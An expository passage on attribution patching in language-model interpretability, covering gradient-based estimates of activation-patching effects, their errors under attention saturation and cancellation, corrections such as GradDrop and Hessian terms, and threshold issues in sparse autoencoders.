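Even a bound of 10 limits only the length of the gradient. The gradient can still reverse between nearby inputs, as in the earlier example of sin(kx)/k.

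### Attribution patching

Activation patching directly tests which component of a language model caused an answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They then repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second, and measure how much the probability of "Spain" changes.

Each replacement needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

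estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Here a is the component's activation in the first run, a′ is its activation in the second, and M is the output measure, such as the log-probability of "Spain". This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The formula is the same linear approximation that justifies saliency maps, with a′ − a as the step. This step spans the difference between two prompts and can be large, so the estimate can be badly wrong even if every derivative exists. If the curvature is bounded, a step ten times as long raises the bound on the error by a factor of 100.

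When attention is saturated, a gradient-based estimate can be much smaller than the true effect of a change. Suppose a token divides its attention between two others whose scores differ by 6, so the favoured one has a weight of 0.998. If an intervention reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The slope of the softmax at the starting point is only 0.0025. Multiplying it by the step of −6 gives an estimate of −0.015, about 3% of the true change.

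### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues found that such errors hid important queries and keys in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Their fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct change in the weight, −0.498. For all queries and keys together, the extra calculation takes less compute than two forward passes.

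They also found errors when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. Their method, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so the two effects don't cancel in every estimate. It needs one backward pass per layer.

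Two of the three worst missed neurons that GradDrop recovered had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation does not explain it.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to choose candidates and activation patching to check them. The check removes false positives but does not recover components that attribution patching missed. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, they patch random groups of the remaining components and test the results statistically.

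Another way to address saturation is to average the gradient over a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Edge attribution patching scores the connections between components, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describe a version that averages gradients as the input vectors move in a straight line from one prompt to the other. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes each gradient at the middle of a step instead of the end, which reduces the numerical error without extra computation.

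Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

estimated effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a and H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. As with the Hessian penalty used in training, this does not require computing the whole matrix. For large steps, they divide the replacement into several smaller ones and apply the correction to each.

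The attention example shows why the smaller steps matter:

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact | −0.498 |
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.015 |
| Gradient and Hessian at the starting point | −0.059 |
| Average of five gradients, each at the end of a step | −0.646 |
| Average of five gradients, each at the middle of a step | −0.498 |
| Gradient and Hessian at the start of each of five steps | −0.488 |

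At a saturated point the second derivative is also small, so a single correction recovers little of the missing effect.

### How large the errors are in real models

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with activation patching in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" in the name task and recalled facts in the fact task. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects.

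| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated Gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

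These models all use smooth activation functions, so kinks did not cause the errors. In Pythia-410M, the replacement was so large that a single correction more than doubled the error. Integrated Gradients would have taken about 25 days per task on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B, while a single correction took 2 to 29 hours on the larger models.

Curvature does not easily explain the remaining errors on the fact task. Integrating the gradient along the path of a replacement gives the replacement's exact effect, with enough points. Five corrections and Integrated Gradients approximate that integral in different ways. In Gemma-2-2B, their estimates agree almost perfectly, but both are about 40% away from the measured effect. A mismatch between the path and the measured replacement could produce this pattern.

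A neuron's own activation function is a poor predictor of the error. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the function's second derivative and the curvature of the full network's response, which was 2 to 66 times as large. Correcting with that derivative alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

They therefore flag a component as unreliable when the Hessian term is large compared with the first estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large.

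*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and halves the gradient through gated units to prevent double counting. For x times SiLU(x) at x = 10, the output is about 100, but the gradient times the input is about 200, because both factors depend on x. The paper reports closer agreement with activation patching, but the coefficients are no longer the network's derivatives.

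### Thresholds in sparse autoencoders

Tools for interpreting a model can introduce kinks and jumps even when the model itself is smooth. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite an internal activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The encoder computes a score for each feature and sets most scores to zero, using ReLU, JumpReLU or a top-k rule that keeps only the k highest scores.

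An inactive feature's output has zero gradient with respect to its score, however close that score is to the threshold. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1, scores of 0.99 and −5 both give an output of 0 and a slope of 0. Raising the first score by 0.02 would switch the feature on, with an output of 1.01, while the same increase to the second would leave the output at 0.

A top-k rule also makes each feature depend on the others. A feature can switch off without any change in its own score, because another feature's score has overtaken it.

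Attribution patching can largely avoid the problem by taking the gradient with respect to the feature's output instead of its score. Suppose the score is 0.99 in the first run and 1.5 in the second, and the model's output rises by 2 for each unit of the feature's output. The feature's output goes from 0 to 1.5, so the true effect is 3.

| Where the researcher takes the gradient | Estimated effect |
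|---|---|
| With respect to the score, in the first run | 0 |
| With respect to the score, averaged along the path | 1 |
| With respect to the feature's output | 3 |

Averaging over the scores misses the jump of 1 at the threshold, which changes the model's output by 2. The gradient with respect to the feature's output is nonzero even when the feature is off, because it measures how the rest of the model would respond if the feature were on. The estimate is exact here because that response is linear. In a real model, curvature in later layers still causes errors.

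This works for a feature that switches on or off between the two runs, but it does not show how close a feature came to switching if it stayed off in both. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, has a similar limit because its graphs leave out inactive features. It makes the direct effects between active features linear by fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt.

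The Hessian correction does not help either, because the second derivative of ReLU or JumpReLU is zero away from the threshold. Zhang and Wang also identify the encoder as a source of error, but leave the size of that error to later work.

Training a JumpReLU autoencoder raises the same difficulty, because a small change in a threshold usually has no effect on the output. The standard solution is a straight-through estimator, which uses an artificial slope in a narrow band around the threshold during the backward pass. This lets training adjust the thresholds, but the artificial slope does not describe the trained encoder.

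For an inactive feature, a researcher can report the distance to the threshold instead of the gradient. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the smallest change in the model's activation that would switch the feature on has length (θ − z)/‖w‖, where z is the score, θ is the threshold and w is the feature's encoder weight vector. With θ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, the length is 0.005 for a score of 0.99 and 3 for a score of −5.
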